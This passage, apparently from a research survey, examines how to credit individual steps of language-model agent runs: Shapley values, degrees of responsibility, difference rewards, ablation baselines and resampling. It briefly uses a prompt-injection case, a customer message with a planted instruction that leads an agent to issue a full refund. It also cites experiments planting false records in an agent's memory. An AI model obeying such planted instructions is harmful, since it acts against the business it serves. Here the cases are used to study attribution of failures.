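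But a tester who sees only ½ and ½ can't tell whether the agent could have skipped a query. The shares also depend on how the tester counts steps. If the agent makes the same documentation query twice and the code query once, each of the three queries gets a third, so repeating the documentation query raises its total share from half to two thirds. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) applies this equal division to whole attempts. Attempts that follow the same reasoning path share that path's value equally, whereas leave-one-out would treat each as dispensable.

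### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade causes instead of dividing a reward. They start from the 2001 Halpern-Pearl definition and give each cause a degree of responsibility of

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must take different values before the outcome depends on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In variant A, the answer depends on the documentation query once we suppose that the code query failed. That is one change, so the degree is ½. When the answer needs both queries, no change is necessary and each has degree 1.

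The grade therefore separates the two cases that the Shapley value merges, but the grades need not sum to the reward. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's grade is 1/6 and the total is 11/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a grade of 1 and the total is 6. The Shapley value would give each winning voter 1/11 in the first election and, with the losing votes held fixed, 1/6 in the second.

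According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), the exact value of an event's degree of responsibility may not mean much, but it can be used to rank events by causal relevance. It can also measure redundancy. Chockler and Halpern note that if three states of a system each have degree 1/3 for meeting a requirement, the system can survive the failure of any two of them. This would help someone check how well an agent tolerates broken tools, but a training method that divides a single reward among steps would have to rescale the degrees first.

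### Credit for each change in expected reward

Many training methods credit each step with the change in expected reward that it brings, which is the rule behind RUDDER, rather than removing steps. Suppose the expected reward in variant A is 0.5 before the first query, because the agent often answers without looking anything up. The documentation query raises it to 1 and the code query leaves it there, so the first sufficient step gets all the available credit, 0.5, and its duplicate gets 0. If the code query came first, the credits would be reversed. If the agent launched both queries at once, the credits would depend on which result the log happened to list first.

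*SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Shapley average reduces to this rule if the recorded order is the only one allowed. The credits still add up, but steps that contribute equally no longer get equal shares.

Giving a duplicate step no credit can help in training. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, credit each step with the change in value it produces. These changes sum to the final value minus the initial one, so an agent can't earn more by padding its run with redundant searches. They estimate the value from the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer, given everything the agent has read so far. The value after k steps is log(d₀/dₖ), where d₀ is the initial distance from certainty and dₖ is the distance after k steps, both measured by the answer's average negative log-probability plus a small constant. A step that halves the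 remaining distance earns log 2. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) uses a simpler rule, marking the first sufficient step as the first search whose results contain the text of the correct answer.

When steps work together, the credit each one gets depends heavily on how value is defined. Tao and colleagues use an estimate of how ready the agent is to answer now. The number of ticks is of little use by itself, so the second query gets nearly all the credit. If value is the policy's expected reward, a second query that the agent always makes after the first gets no credit, for the same reason that an action the agent always takes has an advantage of zero.

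| Credit for D, then K | Duplicates | Answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Degree of responsibility | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| Change in the reward for answering now | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Tao and colleagues reduce the dependence on order by passing some credit back to earlier steps, because a search may only list links, with the fact appearing after a later click. But this also credits steps that did nothing. If three steps change the value by 0, 1 and 0, and each receives the average of its own change and the next one, the credits become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the first step gets 0.5 whether it found the link or reopened an empty page.

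Bao and colleagues observe that each credit is the difference between two estimates, so its sign is wrong whenever the errors in those estimates differ by enough to outweigh the true change. For a duplicate step the true change is 0, so the errors alone determine whether it appears slightly helpful or slightly harmful.

### Duplicate memories and cloned agents

Yang and colleagues prove the harmful counterpart of variant A. Suppose either of two memory records alone lowers the expected reward by Δ, and having both lowers it no further. Leave-one-out then gives each record 0, while the Shapley value gives each −Δ/2. With r such records, the Shapley value gives each −Δ/r.

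They then tested this on an agent that answers questions about long conversations from five retrieved records. In 375 cases they planted one false record that made the answer wrong. In 285 others they planted two paraphrases of the same falsehood, such as the wrong month for someone's trip to Italy. Deleting the records that leave-one-out identified as responsible restored the correct answer in 87.2% of the single-record cases but only 6.3% of the duplicated ones. With MeClear, which estimates Shapley values from 16 random orders, the rates were 89.6% and 68.4%.

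Yang and colleagues built the duplicated cases so that each record would mask the other's effect. The drop from 87.2% to 6.3% therefore measures how badly leave-one-out does when duplicates exist, not how often duplicates occur. MeClear also tests each deletion and keeps it only if the answer recovers, which probably accounts for some of its advantage. Its task is also easier than testing agent steps, because a record can be removed from a fixed list without changing how the agent obtained the rest.

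The individual estimates are rough. For a question about how some dogs reacted to snow, the two false paraphrases received −0.281 and −0.156, although either one alone reduced the reward from 1 to 0. The theorem would give −0.5 each, but it assumes that a false record lowers the reward by the same amount whatever else the agent has read. In practice, a false record can't lower the reward if the agent would have answered wrongly anyway.

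Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared leave-one-out with exact Shapley values for teams of three agents answering medical questions. The rank correlation over 50 cases was 0.575, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In one case, the Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0 points and the leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0. These figures fit a team in which the first agent's work was worth 6 points alone, but the second agent's work covered the same 6 points and added 8 more. Leave-one-out credits only the 8 points that no other agent covered.

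Jiang and colleagues then gave every agent an identical clone, and the correlation fell to 0. This was inevitable, because removing one agent cannot lower the score while its clone remains. The earlier case is more informative because it shows that leave-one-out also misses credit when agents overlap only partly and nobody created the overlap on purpose.

### A result nobody read and a query nobody made

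The Shapley value shares credit between duplicates, but it doesn't detect preemption. In variant C, v is the same as in variant A, so each query gets ½, including the code query whose result the agent never read.

When the causal model includes extra variables that record which result the agent read, the two queries have different degrees of responsibility. The documentation query has degree 1 and the code query has degree 0, just as Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw 1 and Billy's 0. If the modeller considers it unreasonable that the agent would have only the code result and still ignore it, and so rules that situation out, the documentation query drops to ½ but the code query stays at 0.

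*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) defends equal shares even here. It imagines two assassins who shoot the same person at once, neither knowing of the other, and argues that we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. A similar argument supports equal credit in training, because the two queries were equally good choices when the agent launched them, and the order in which the results came back was luck. But this argument doesn't help someone who wants to know which source supplied the answer.

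The Shapley value does worse on Variant B. The record contains only the documentation query, and with re-run continuations v({D}) = 1 and v(∅) = 0.9. With one query there is only one order, so the documentation query gets 0.1, the same as its leave-one-out score. No step gets the other 0.9, because it is the starting value v(∅).

The tester could add the backup as a second player and forbid any other queries. Then v(∅) = 0, v({D}) = 1, v({K}) = 0.9 and v({D, K}) = 1, which gives

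φ_D = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.55

φ_K = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0 = 0.45

This rescues the documentation query, but it also awards almost half of the reward to a query that the agent never made.

### Subsets that no policy would produce

Averaging over orders also requires a value for every subset of the steps, and most subsets of a real run are unrealistic. An agent can't open a file before the search that revealed its name. In a run of ten steps where each depends on the one before, only 11 of the 1,024 subsets are possible beginnings of the run. Only one of the 3,628,800 orders is feasible, but the Shapley value gives all of them equal weight.

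A tester can average over only the orders that respect the dependencies between steps. If two queries both depend on reading the task but not on each other, they can come in either order, and each still gets a credit of ½. This works for queries that the agent launched together. If the agent chose the second query after reading the first result, someone has to judge whether the second could have come first.

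In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replace a subset of actions instead of deleting them, drawing each replacement from a baseline policy, usually the agent's own. The other actions stay as recorded until the run's state differs from the recorded one, after which the policy chooses new actions. When the baseline is the agent's own policy, the agent could have produced every altered run. They prove that training on the resulting credits leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

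In one of their tests, a 100-step task, the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin flip does. The method correctly gave the last action no credit on the coin-flip branch. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, it learned the task more reliably than the alternatives, though several simpler methods did as well or better without noise. In another task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row. Only the full method succeeded on chains longer than ten, but its estimates became noisier as the chains grew, because random replacements almost never leave a long path intact.

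These are small simulated environments in which an altered run can return to its recorded state. A language-model agent's state includes everything it has read, so after one changed step it never returns. Suppose an agent decides on each of two successive queries by a coin flip, and happens to make both, as in variant A. If the tester redraws the documentation query, the agent makes it again half the time. Otherwise the history is different, so the agent also decides afresh about the code query, and it ends up with no result one time in four. Redrawing only the code query costs nothing, and redrawing both again costs 0.25. The Shapley values are

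φ_D = ½ × 0.25 + ½ × (0.25 − 0) = 0.25

φ_K = ½ × 0 + ½ × (0.25 − 0.25) = 0

These are the successive changes in expected reward, which is 0.75 before the first query and 1 after it. If the tester could change the documentation query and keep the code query, as when the agent launches both at once, each query would get 0.125. So for queries made in sequence, requiring realistic runs restores the rule that the first sufficient step gets all the credit.

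The credits also depend on the baseline. Li and colleagues analysed a 13-step route on which an agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. Nearly every step received similar credit when the baseline was random actions, but the steps after the door received almost none when the baseline already moved towards the destination without accounting for walls.

### Costs and shortcuts

Computing exact Shapley values for n steps requires scoring all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. With three agents, Jiang and colleagues needed 7 runs and about 96 model calls per question, compared with 4 runs and 55 calls for leave-one-out. With four agents, they needed 15 runs and 207 calls. Twenty steps have more than a million subsets.

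Sampling random orders takes less computation. Yang and colleagues show that with n steps and L sampled orders, the probability that any share is off by ε or more is at most 2n × exp(−Lε²/2). For 20 steps, keeping every error below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 1,337 orders by this formula, or more than 25,000 partial runs. This is a worst-case figure, so fewer orders are often enough. Li and colleagues reduce the computation further by using each altered run to update the estimates for all the steps at once. They trained with one altered run per episode on the 100-step task and 16 on the chains of choices. With 16, their method needed fewer episodes than the methods it was compared with, but it did not reduce the total amount of simulation.

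Some shortcuts for computing the Shapley value lose its ability to divide credit among duplicates. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents its credits for teams of agents as based on the Shapley value, but to save computation it scores each worker by how much the reward drops when that worker alone is masked. This is leave-one-out, so two workers who duplicate each other would again score 0.

Bao and colleagues avoid altered runs altogether. They train a network to predict the reward from numerical encodings of the question and the steps, fade all the encodings in together from blank to full, and credit each one with its effect on the prediction along the way. If the network had learned D + K − DK for two duplicates, each would get

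∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = ½

where α is the degree of fading. This keeps the equal split without running impossible trajectories, although a half-faded step is not a possible step either, and the credits describe the network's predictions, not the agent's behaviour. Training on them instead of on successive value changes raised the score for locating errors in mathematical solutions from 35.5 to 50.2. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when the question had no share of the credit, which suggests that the method is sensitive to what counts as a player.

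Jiang and colleagues propose estimating contributions from the original run alone. A language model traces each scored part of the answer back to the earlier content that supports it, records which agents' work would have been enough, and computes Shapley values from that logic. The results had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the exact values, well above leave-one-out. In variant B, the method should credit the documentation query, because the run contains no code query to share the credit. However, it depends on the model identifying every source of support, which the model can fail to do when agents duplicate each other. In one medical case, two agents each identified a patient's ulcers as likely leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, and either answer deserved the 7 available points. The model accepted the first agent's wording and rejected the second's as too definite, so the first agent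 received all 7 points instead of 3.5.

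## How the replacement step determines the measured effect

To find out how much the documentation query helped, a tester has to compare the run with one that lacks that query. Several different runs fit that description. The agent could have opened the source code first, worded the query differently, received a blank result or answered from memory, and these alternatives can have very different success rates.

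### Rather than what?

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer includes the alternatives to the cause and the effect in the causal relation itself. Most theories treat causation as a relation between two events, but his has four terms, in the form "c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*. Rival contrastive theories add an alternative only to the cause or only to the effect.

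In variant B, querying the documentation raised the probability of success from 0.9 to 1 compared with querying the code, and from 0 to 1 compared with looking nothing up. The disagreement over whether the effect is 0.1 or 1 is therefore partly about what to compare the query with.

The measured effect also depends on which outcomes are compared. If the backup code search is slower, the documentation query caused the answer to arrive after two seconds rather than ten, even if the backup never fails. Measuring this difference requires a reward that includes a penalty for time, rather than one that is only 0 or 1.

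Stating the contrast makes an ambiguous question precise, but redundancy can still hide a step's contribution. In variant A, the agent already has the value from the code, so it will answer correctly with almost any harmless replacement for the documentation query.

### Removing an event or altering it

Lewis's original theory uses the most similar world in which the cause did not occur. His later article *Causation as Influence* (2000) points out that the most similar way for an event not to occur is for a nearly identical event to take its place. Suppose the agent searches for "connection timeout" and the tester substitutes "timeout connection". The results and the answer stay the same, so the original query appears to have made no difference.

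One remedy is to imagine the event completely removed from history, with nothing similar in its place. *The Non-occurrence of Events* (2016) calls this the excision standard. Under the change standard, any small difference means that the event did not occur. If Suzy breaks a bottle by throwing a heavy red ball, replacing it with an equally heavy green ball would still break the bottle, but removing the throw altogether would leave the bottle intact. The article concludes that counterfactual theories should apply the excision standard to the cause and the change standard to the effect.

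L. A. Paul and Ned Hall ask what remains when we excise an event such as Suzy throwing a ball. If nothing remains, a void suddenly appears where Suzy and the ball were and disturbs everything around it, so almost any event would seem to have a huge number of effects. In response, *The Non-occurrence of Events* proposes removing only the features that matter in the context, here the throwing, and taking what Suzy does instead from the most similar world without a throw. She might just keep hold of the ball. The corresponding replacement for an agent's step is whatever the agent would otherwise have done at that point, whereas a blank message is more like the void.

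In the 2000 article, Lewis prefers another remedy: considering a range of alterations to the cause. One event influences another if many moderately different versions of the first would have led to different versions of the second. Suppose a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the higher rank. Silencing either officer would change nothing. But the soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", while a different order from the sergeant would have had no effect, so they advance because of the major.

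The same test works on variant C, where the agent receives both results but reads only the documentation. Suppose both give the timeout as 30 seconds. Deleting either one leaves the answer correct. But if the tester changes the documentation result to 45, the agent answers 45, while changing the code result has no effect. The tester can therefore tell which source the agent used without intervening inside the language model.

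An alteration can also create a problem the original run did not have. In variant A the agent reads both results, so changing one makes them conflict, and the agent may run a third query to see which is right. In other cases no alteration changes the outcome. Lewis imagines a neuroscientist who reads Jones's brain and would take control if Jones were about to do anything other than what she wants. She never needs to step in, so Jones's own brain state causes his behaviour, but no change to that brain state would have changed his behaviour. An agent that checks every draft answer against the source code and corrects it has the same structure. The documentation supplied the draft, but altering the documentation never changes the final answer. Lewis returns to chains of dependence for such cases, and a tester could similarly compare the drafts instead of the final answers.

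### Difference rewards

Engineers faced a similar choice when they trained large groups of programs to work together. If every program receives the group's total reward, each one has trouble detecting its own contribution. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, therefore subtract a baseline from the reward of each program i:

Uᵢ(z) = G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ)

Here z is the joint action of the whole group, G(z) is the group's reward, and z₋ᵢ is the action of everyone except i. The baseline D may depend on what the other programs do but not on what i does, so for given actions by the others, it lowers i's reward by the same amount whichever option i chooses. Any change in i's action that raises i's reward therefore also raises the group's.

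One option is to clamp i's action to a fixed default c, so that D = G(z₋ᵢ, c). Wolpert and Tumer call the result the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film. If the default is to do nothing, this utility measures what the group gains from having i take part. Another is to average over the actions i might have taken, so that D = E[G(z) | z₋ᵢ]. This gives the Aristocrat Utility, which closely resembles the advantage because it compares an action with the program's average behaviour.

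A group of agents can learn at very different speeds depending on which default action replaces an agent's own when its credit is calculated. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer simulated 60 agents that chose which nights of the week to visit a bar, where an evening was worth little if too few or too many came. They tried three defaults: no nights, all seven nights, and an average action that counted as one seventh of each possible choice. The average default did well in every version of the task. The all-nights default did badly when agents went out on only a few nights but caught up when they went out on six. The no-nights default did slightly worse as the number of nights rose. So a default seems to work best when it is close to what the agents usually do.

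*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2003) tested the Aristocrat Utility on another task, in which each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set and the group tried to make the chosen devices' errors cancel out. With 100 agents, the Aristocrat Utility gave the best results, while agents that received only the group's reward struggled to learn.

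When a program learns from the Aristocrat Utility, its behaviour changes, and so does the average used to calculate its reward. A fixed default avoids this. An average action can also be impossible to carry out. Nobody can attend one seventh of every night, but the researchers who ran the bar simulation only had to put that fraction into a formula. A language-model agent can't send the average of three messages, so a tester has to run each message separately and average the outcomes.

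Difference rewards keep the other agents' actions fixed, which is similar to replacing one step and copying the rest of the run unchanged. If the rest is re-run instead, an unusual replacement can also change the later steps.

### One decision and five baselines

Suppose an agent chooses among three actions. It takes a with probability 0.6, b with probability 0.3 and c with probability 0.1. After each action, the same policy finishes the run. An empty step in place of the action leads to success 10% of the time, and a correction written by an expert always does. The last five columns show each action's credit against a different baseline:

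| Action | Success rate | Empty step | Policy average | Redraw without this action | Plain mean of the other two | Expert correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | +0.80 | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| b | 0.8 | +0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| c | 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.60 | −0.67 | −0.65 | −0.80 |

The run and the action are the same across each row, yet the credit of a ranges from −0.10 to +0.80.

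The +0.80 is how much better the run does with *a* than with a blank at that point, so it includes any harm the blank itself causes. Even *c* has positive credit by this measure, although the agent would succeed four times as often if it chose again.

The policy average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.80, so a has an advantage of +0.10. This is the right comparison for deciding whether training should make a more likely. The three advantages sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. Training on them favours a over c and gives no push to b, because b's advantage is zero.

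Someone investigating a single run may instead want to know how the agent would have done if it had chosen something other than a. Without a, the agent picks b three times as often as c, and its success rate is (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.65. The credit of a is +0.25. In general, this credit equals the advantage divided by the probability of choosing a different action, here 0.10 / 0.4.

The two contrasts always have the same sign, but they can rank actions differently. Suppose a policy takes actions x, y and z with probabilities 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, and their success rates are 0.85, 0.95 and 0.45. The advantages are +0.055 for x and +0.155 for y. If the redraw excludes the tested action, the contrast is +0.275 for x and +0.163 for y, because z, which has the lowest success rate, usually replaces x, while x usually replaces y. This contrast is therefore unreliable for identifying the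 best action.

The plain mean of b and c is 0.5, which makes the credit of a +0.40. This compares a with an option picked from a list with equal probability, regardless of how often the agent would choose each one. The credit therefore depends on which options are listed. Adding a hopeless fourth option that the agent would never take raises the credit of a to +0.57, while its advantage stays at +0.10.

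Step *a* scores −0.10 when compared with the expert's correction, meaning that the correction would have raised the agent's chance of success by 0.10. No step can score above zero in this comparison because the correction always succeeds. The comparison is useful for deciding where a repair would help most, but it doesn't show whether *a* was a good choice for this agent.

The contrasts also differ in how many runs they need. For a difference of 0.10 to be twice its standard error, the tester needs about 100 runs with a and 100 with an action from the policy. A difference of 0.80 needs only a few runs. This makes the empty step tempting, because it produces large, clear effects even when the agent's real choices hardly matter.

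### How a blank message affects later steps

For all three actions, the credit measured against the empty step exceeds the advantage by exactly 0.70. Chen and colleagues analyse this offset for teams of language-model agents. Their first proposition assumes that the tested agent sometimes sends a non-empty message. It also assumes that the system builds each later agent's input by inserting earlier messages into a template, so that a message inserted word for word can be read back from the input.

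Let P be the distribution of inputs that a later agent reads when the tested agent acts normally, and P₀ the distribution when a blank replaces the tested message. Total variation distance, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The proposition gives a lower bound on the shift in what the later agent reads:

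TV(P, P₀) ≥ π(S | h)

S is the set of messages that lead only to inputs a blank could never produce. The proof uses the probability that the later agent reads such an input. This probability is zero with the blank. In normal operation, it is at least the probability that the tested agent sends a message in S, so the two distributions must differ by at least that much.

If the later agent reads the message word for word, S contains every message except the blank, and the bound becomes 1 − π(blank | h). If the sending agent never sends blanks, the distance is 1 and the deletion is entirely off-distribution, because the later agent receives only inputs that it would never see in a normal run.

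The effect on the reward may be much smaller. Let V(o) be the expected reward once the later agent has read input o. Chen and colleagues define the ablation bias as

B = E[V(o) under P] − E[V(o) under P₀]

and prove that

|B| ≤ osc(V) × TV(P, P₀)

where osc(V) is the difference between the highest and lowest values of V. In the worked decision, suppose that the next step reads the tested step word for word and that nothing else affects its input. V then runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so the bias can be at most 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. It is actually 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

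B is the difference between two true averages, which are 0.70 apart. More runs would make the estimates of those averages more precise but would not reduce B. B is a bias only if the tester wants to estimate the advantage. As an estimate of how much better a is than a blank, +0.80 is unbiased.

The order of a, b and c stays the same because each score rises by the same 0.70, just as the baseline in a difference reward affects all of a program's options equally. Comparing steps from different decisions is less reliable because the offset can differ. Suppose that later in the run the agent chooses equally often between d, which succeeds 90% of the time, and e, which succeeds 50% of the time. The policy average is 70%, so d has an advantage of +0.20, twice that of a. If the agent still succeeds 65% of the time with a blank in place of d, then d scores +0.25 against the blank, while a scores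 +0.80. A tester who ranked the steps by ablation would conclude that a mattered more than three times as much as d.

Chen and colleagues also measured the offset on 150 mathematics problems, using a team in which one agent wrote a plan, a second wrote a solution and a third checked it. They compared the success rate with the first agent's normal plans to the success rate with an empty plan. Their main analysis covers the half of the problems where the plan most influenced the final answer. On 52 of these, the estimated success rate differed between plans. The offset averaged only +0.02 on those problems, but the middle half of the values ran from −0.08 to +0.19, so deleting the plan sometimes helped. On the other 23, the estimated success rate was the same for every plan, and the offset was exactly zero in all but one case, mostly because either every run solved the problem or every run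 failed.

The average absolute bias on the 52 problems was 0.20. Part of this must be sampling noise, since each problem had only 16 runs with normal plans. The near-zero average is unsurprising, because the later agents could still read the problem and solve it themselves. A blank plan might do much more damage in a team where only one agent sees some essential information. Replacing the plan with a fixed placeholder message instead of an empty message made no detectable difference.

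### Drawing the alternatives from the agent

Chen and colleagues' own method, C3, avoids blanks. It restores the history before a message, draws n messages from the policy, and continues the run several times from each. If every message gets the same number of continuations, the credit of message j is

Âⱼ = Q̂ⱼ − (average of Q̂ₖ over the other n − 1 messages)

where Q̂ is the average reward over a message's continuations. The baseline leaves out draw j, but not other draws that happen to be identical. If the first draw is a, the next is again a with probability 0.6, so the expected baseline is 0.80 and the expected credit is +0.10. Leaving out every copy of a would give +0.25.

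They prove that this estimate of the advantage is unbiased if the recorded history contains everything that affects the rest of the run, or if the system redraws any missing random element from its proper distribution. The remaining error is sampling noise. With a fixed budget of B continuations at a decision, its variance is

σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. With eight continuations, two alternatives give a variance of 0.50σ² and four give 0.67σ², although four provide more comparisons.

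In a team of two agents, C3 ranked the alternative messages at each decision using four continuations per message. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 fresh continuations, close to the 0.73 between two separate sets of 16. A neural network trained to predict the rewards from the same data reached 0.29.

C3 also helped in training. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the mathematics problems in MATH500, while a team trained with a method that gives every message in a run the same credit solved 74.5%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, training with the same-credit method broke down late, and the final team solved 1.9%. A version saved before the breakdown solved 89.0%, compared with 89.5% for the C3 team and 88.5% for the untrained team. Chen and colleagues did not train a team on blank-message ablations, so the experiment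 doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of replacement.

Realistic alternatives can be so similar in value that there is little to measure. Chen and colleagues split the continuations at the opening decision into two halves and compared the resulting rankings. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in the team of two but only 0.01 in a chain of ten agents. The first agent in that chain only restated the problem, and its different restatements led to nearly equal success rates.

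### When the agent has no alternative

Replacing a step with an empty one can produce a large effect even where the agent's choices hardly matter. Resampling can have the opposite fault, because an action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, however much the run depends on it. If training makes the agent in the worked decision always choose action *a*, a redraw that excludes *a* is undefined, but *a* still scores +0.80 against the empty step.

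If resampling produces only copies of the original step a, the test compares a with itself. Any measured difference is noise, and more runs only bring the estimate closer to zero, so the test doesn't measure what a contributes. With a single draw, C3 has no baseline, and the n − 1 in its variance formula becomes zero.

The problem starts before the policy is completely fixed. If the agent takes action a 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% between b and c as before, the advantage of a is only +0.0025. A redraw that excludes a still gives +0.25, but the tester needs about 100 draws on average to find one alternative. Eight draws will all be a 92% of the time.

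Successful training often makes a policy more predictable, so the same recorded step can lose its on-policy credit as the agent improves. A resampling test can give a step zero credit either because the alternatives did equally well or because the agent produced no alternative, and reports should distinguish these two cases.

### Ways to keep the replacement plausible

A tester can make the agent's choices more varied by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities. Applied to whole actions, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities of a, b and c from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The average success rate falls to 0.73 and the credit of a rises to +0.17. The agent could still take any of the replacement actions, but the baseline now describes a more erratic agent than the one under test. An action whose probability is exactly zero stays at zero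 at any temperature.

The tester can also instruct the agent to do something different, then delete the instruction before the run continues. This reliably produces an alternative, but possibly one the agent would never have chosen unprompted. Another model can write the replacement, but it may use wording or plans foreign to the agent. Whoever writes the replacement should see only the history before the replaced step. A writer who knows how the run ended can put later information into the replacement, and the measured effect of the step will then include the effect of that information.

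Lewis's idea of influence suggests using a range of replacements and reporting all the results. For the worked decision, the results would be that a did slightly better than b, much better than c and slightly worse than the expert's correction. This doesn't produce the single number that a training algorithm needs. Someone also has to decide which replacements are close enough to count, since Lewis's phrase "not-too-distant" doesn't specify a limit.

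All these proposals replace the action directly and leave the history before it unchanged. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps the policy and the rules of the environment intact, and changes something earlier that would have led the agent to act differently. When the agent chooses at random, the smallest such change is a different random draw, so the history can stay the same and the result matches a redraw that excludes the original action.

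If an agent always responds to the same history in the same way, it will choose a different step only if the history changes. Suppose an agent always reads the log after an ordinary error, and succeeds 90% of the time. It restarts the program only after an out-of-memory error, and then succeeds 95% of the time. Restarting after the ordinary error would work only 40% of the time. If the tester forces a restart after the ordinary error, reading the log scores 0.90 − 0.40 = +0.50. A backtracking comparison instead changes the fault to an out-of-memory error, so that the agent chooses to restart, and the score becomes 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05. The run without the log is now plausible, but the comparison no longer isolates the effect of reading the log, because the fault has changed too.

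The tester could again isolate an action's effect by trying both responses to the memory error. If reading the log succeeds 70% of the time there, restarting has an advantage of 0.25 over it. But this advantage applies to memory errors and doesn't help with the run the tester set out to explain.

Natural counterfactuals are a compromise between forcing and backtracking. They change earlier events only as far as necessary to make the new situation sufficiently probable. The tester might edit the error message to mention rising memory use, if that were enough to make a restart a reasonable response, and leave the rest of the history alone. This requires a threshold for plausibility and a way to measure how much the history has changed, and neither is straightforward for text. A language model assigns a tiny probability to almost any long message, including its own, so the threshold has to be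 relative to messages of similar length. The model's probabilities are also weak evidence of whether a database or a web server would have returned the edited result.

The amount of backtracking can vary from step to step, so natural counterfactuals don't automatically make effects comparable across a run. Changing one step may require only a different random draw, while changing another requires a different error message or task. For some steps, no history close to the recorded one would lead the agent to act differently, so the method can't estimate an effect.

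## Tests on constructed systems whose causes are known

Even with a plausible replacement, a test can give the wrong verdict, and an ordinary agent run has no list of true causes to check it against. If an ablation gives a step no credit, the step may have done nothing, or the test may have missed its effect. A tester can distinguish these cases in a small artificial system by writing a program that makes choices as an agent would, deciding in advance which choices affect the outcome, and checking whether the test finds them. Urbaniak and colleagues build both preemption and overdetermination into their system.

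### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

Shah defines five interventions on a step. The tester can redraw the action from the unchanged policy, force a particular action, replace the observation, edit the history the agent reads, or switch to a different model from that step on. The tester re-runs the continuation many times to get a distribution of outcomes. Shah bases attribution on the redraw because it does not change the policy or the history.

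The problem is that redrawing a step also redraws every later choice. Suppose a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If the tester redraws the look-up, the agent also decides again whether to pay, and sometimes it refuses. The look-up therefore appears to have helped cause the refund, even though it had no effect on it.

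Shah's remedy is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. If the agent always carries out its decisions, redrawing the payment can't prevent the refund but redrawing the look-up or the decision can, so the rule selects the decision, the later of those two steps. In a constructed three-step system whose middle step was decisive, the rule selected that step, and redrawing the last step had no significant effect.

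A rule that selects only one step can't describe a failure that required two. In another of Shah's systems, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures fit a system in which each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. In a run where both went wrong, redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the probability of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Redrawing only the second leaves the first step wrong and lowers the probability to 0.3. The two effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91.

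The Shapley value divides that 0.91 equally, giving each of the two steps 0.455. Shah's estimates from randomly sampled orders were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for a third step that did not matter. Before rounding, they sum to 0.909. The program therefore computes the Shapley value correctly in this case, where the answer is known.

### A four-step chain

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, puts the redrawing problem into exact numbers with this chain:

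a₀ = 0 or 1, with probability ½ each

a₁ = 0 or 1, with probability ½ each

a₂ = 0 or 1, with probability ½ each

a₃ = a₁ if u₃ < q, and 1 − a₁ otherwise

y = w a₁ + (1 − w) a₃

Step 1 represents a retrieval and step 3 a tool call that acts on it. Steps 0 and 2 have no path to the outcome y. The random number u₃ lies between 0 and 1, and q is 0.9, so the tool call follows the retrieval nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. With w = 0.5, half the outcome comes directly from the retrieval and half from the tool call. In the run that Mahale analyses, the actions are 0, 1, 1 and 1, u₃ is 0.77 and y is 1.

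The first measure is the total effect with fresh randomness. The agent redraws step k and then makes every later choice again with new random numbers:

TE_fresh(k) = E[y after redrawing step k and all later steps] − y

A negative score means that redrawing makes the outcome worse. If the tester redraws the inert step 0, the retrieval and the tool call each become 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average outcome is ½ and the score is −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval, which is the decisive step, gives the same score. Redrawing step 2 leaves the retrieval at 1, and the tool call is then 1 with probability 0.9. The average outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so step 2 scores −0.05, the same as the tool call. Mahale proves that both ties hold in every run of the chain, so no threshold on the size of the score can separate an inert step from the step it is tied with.

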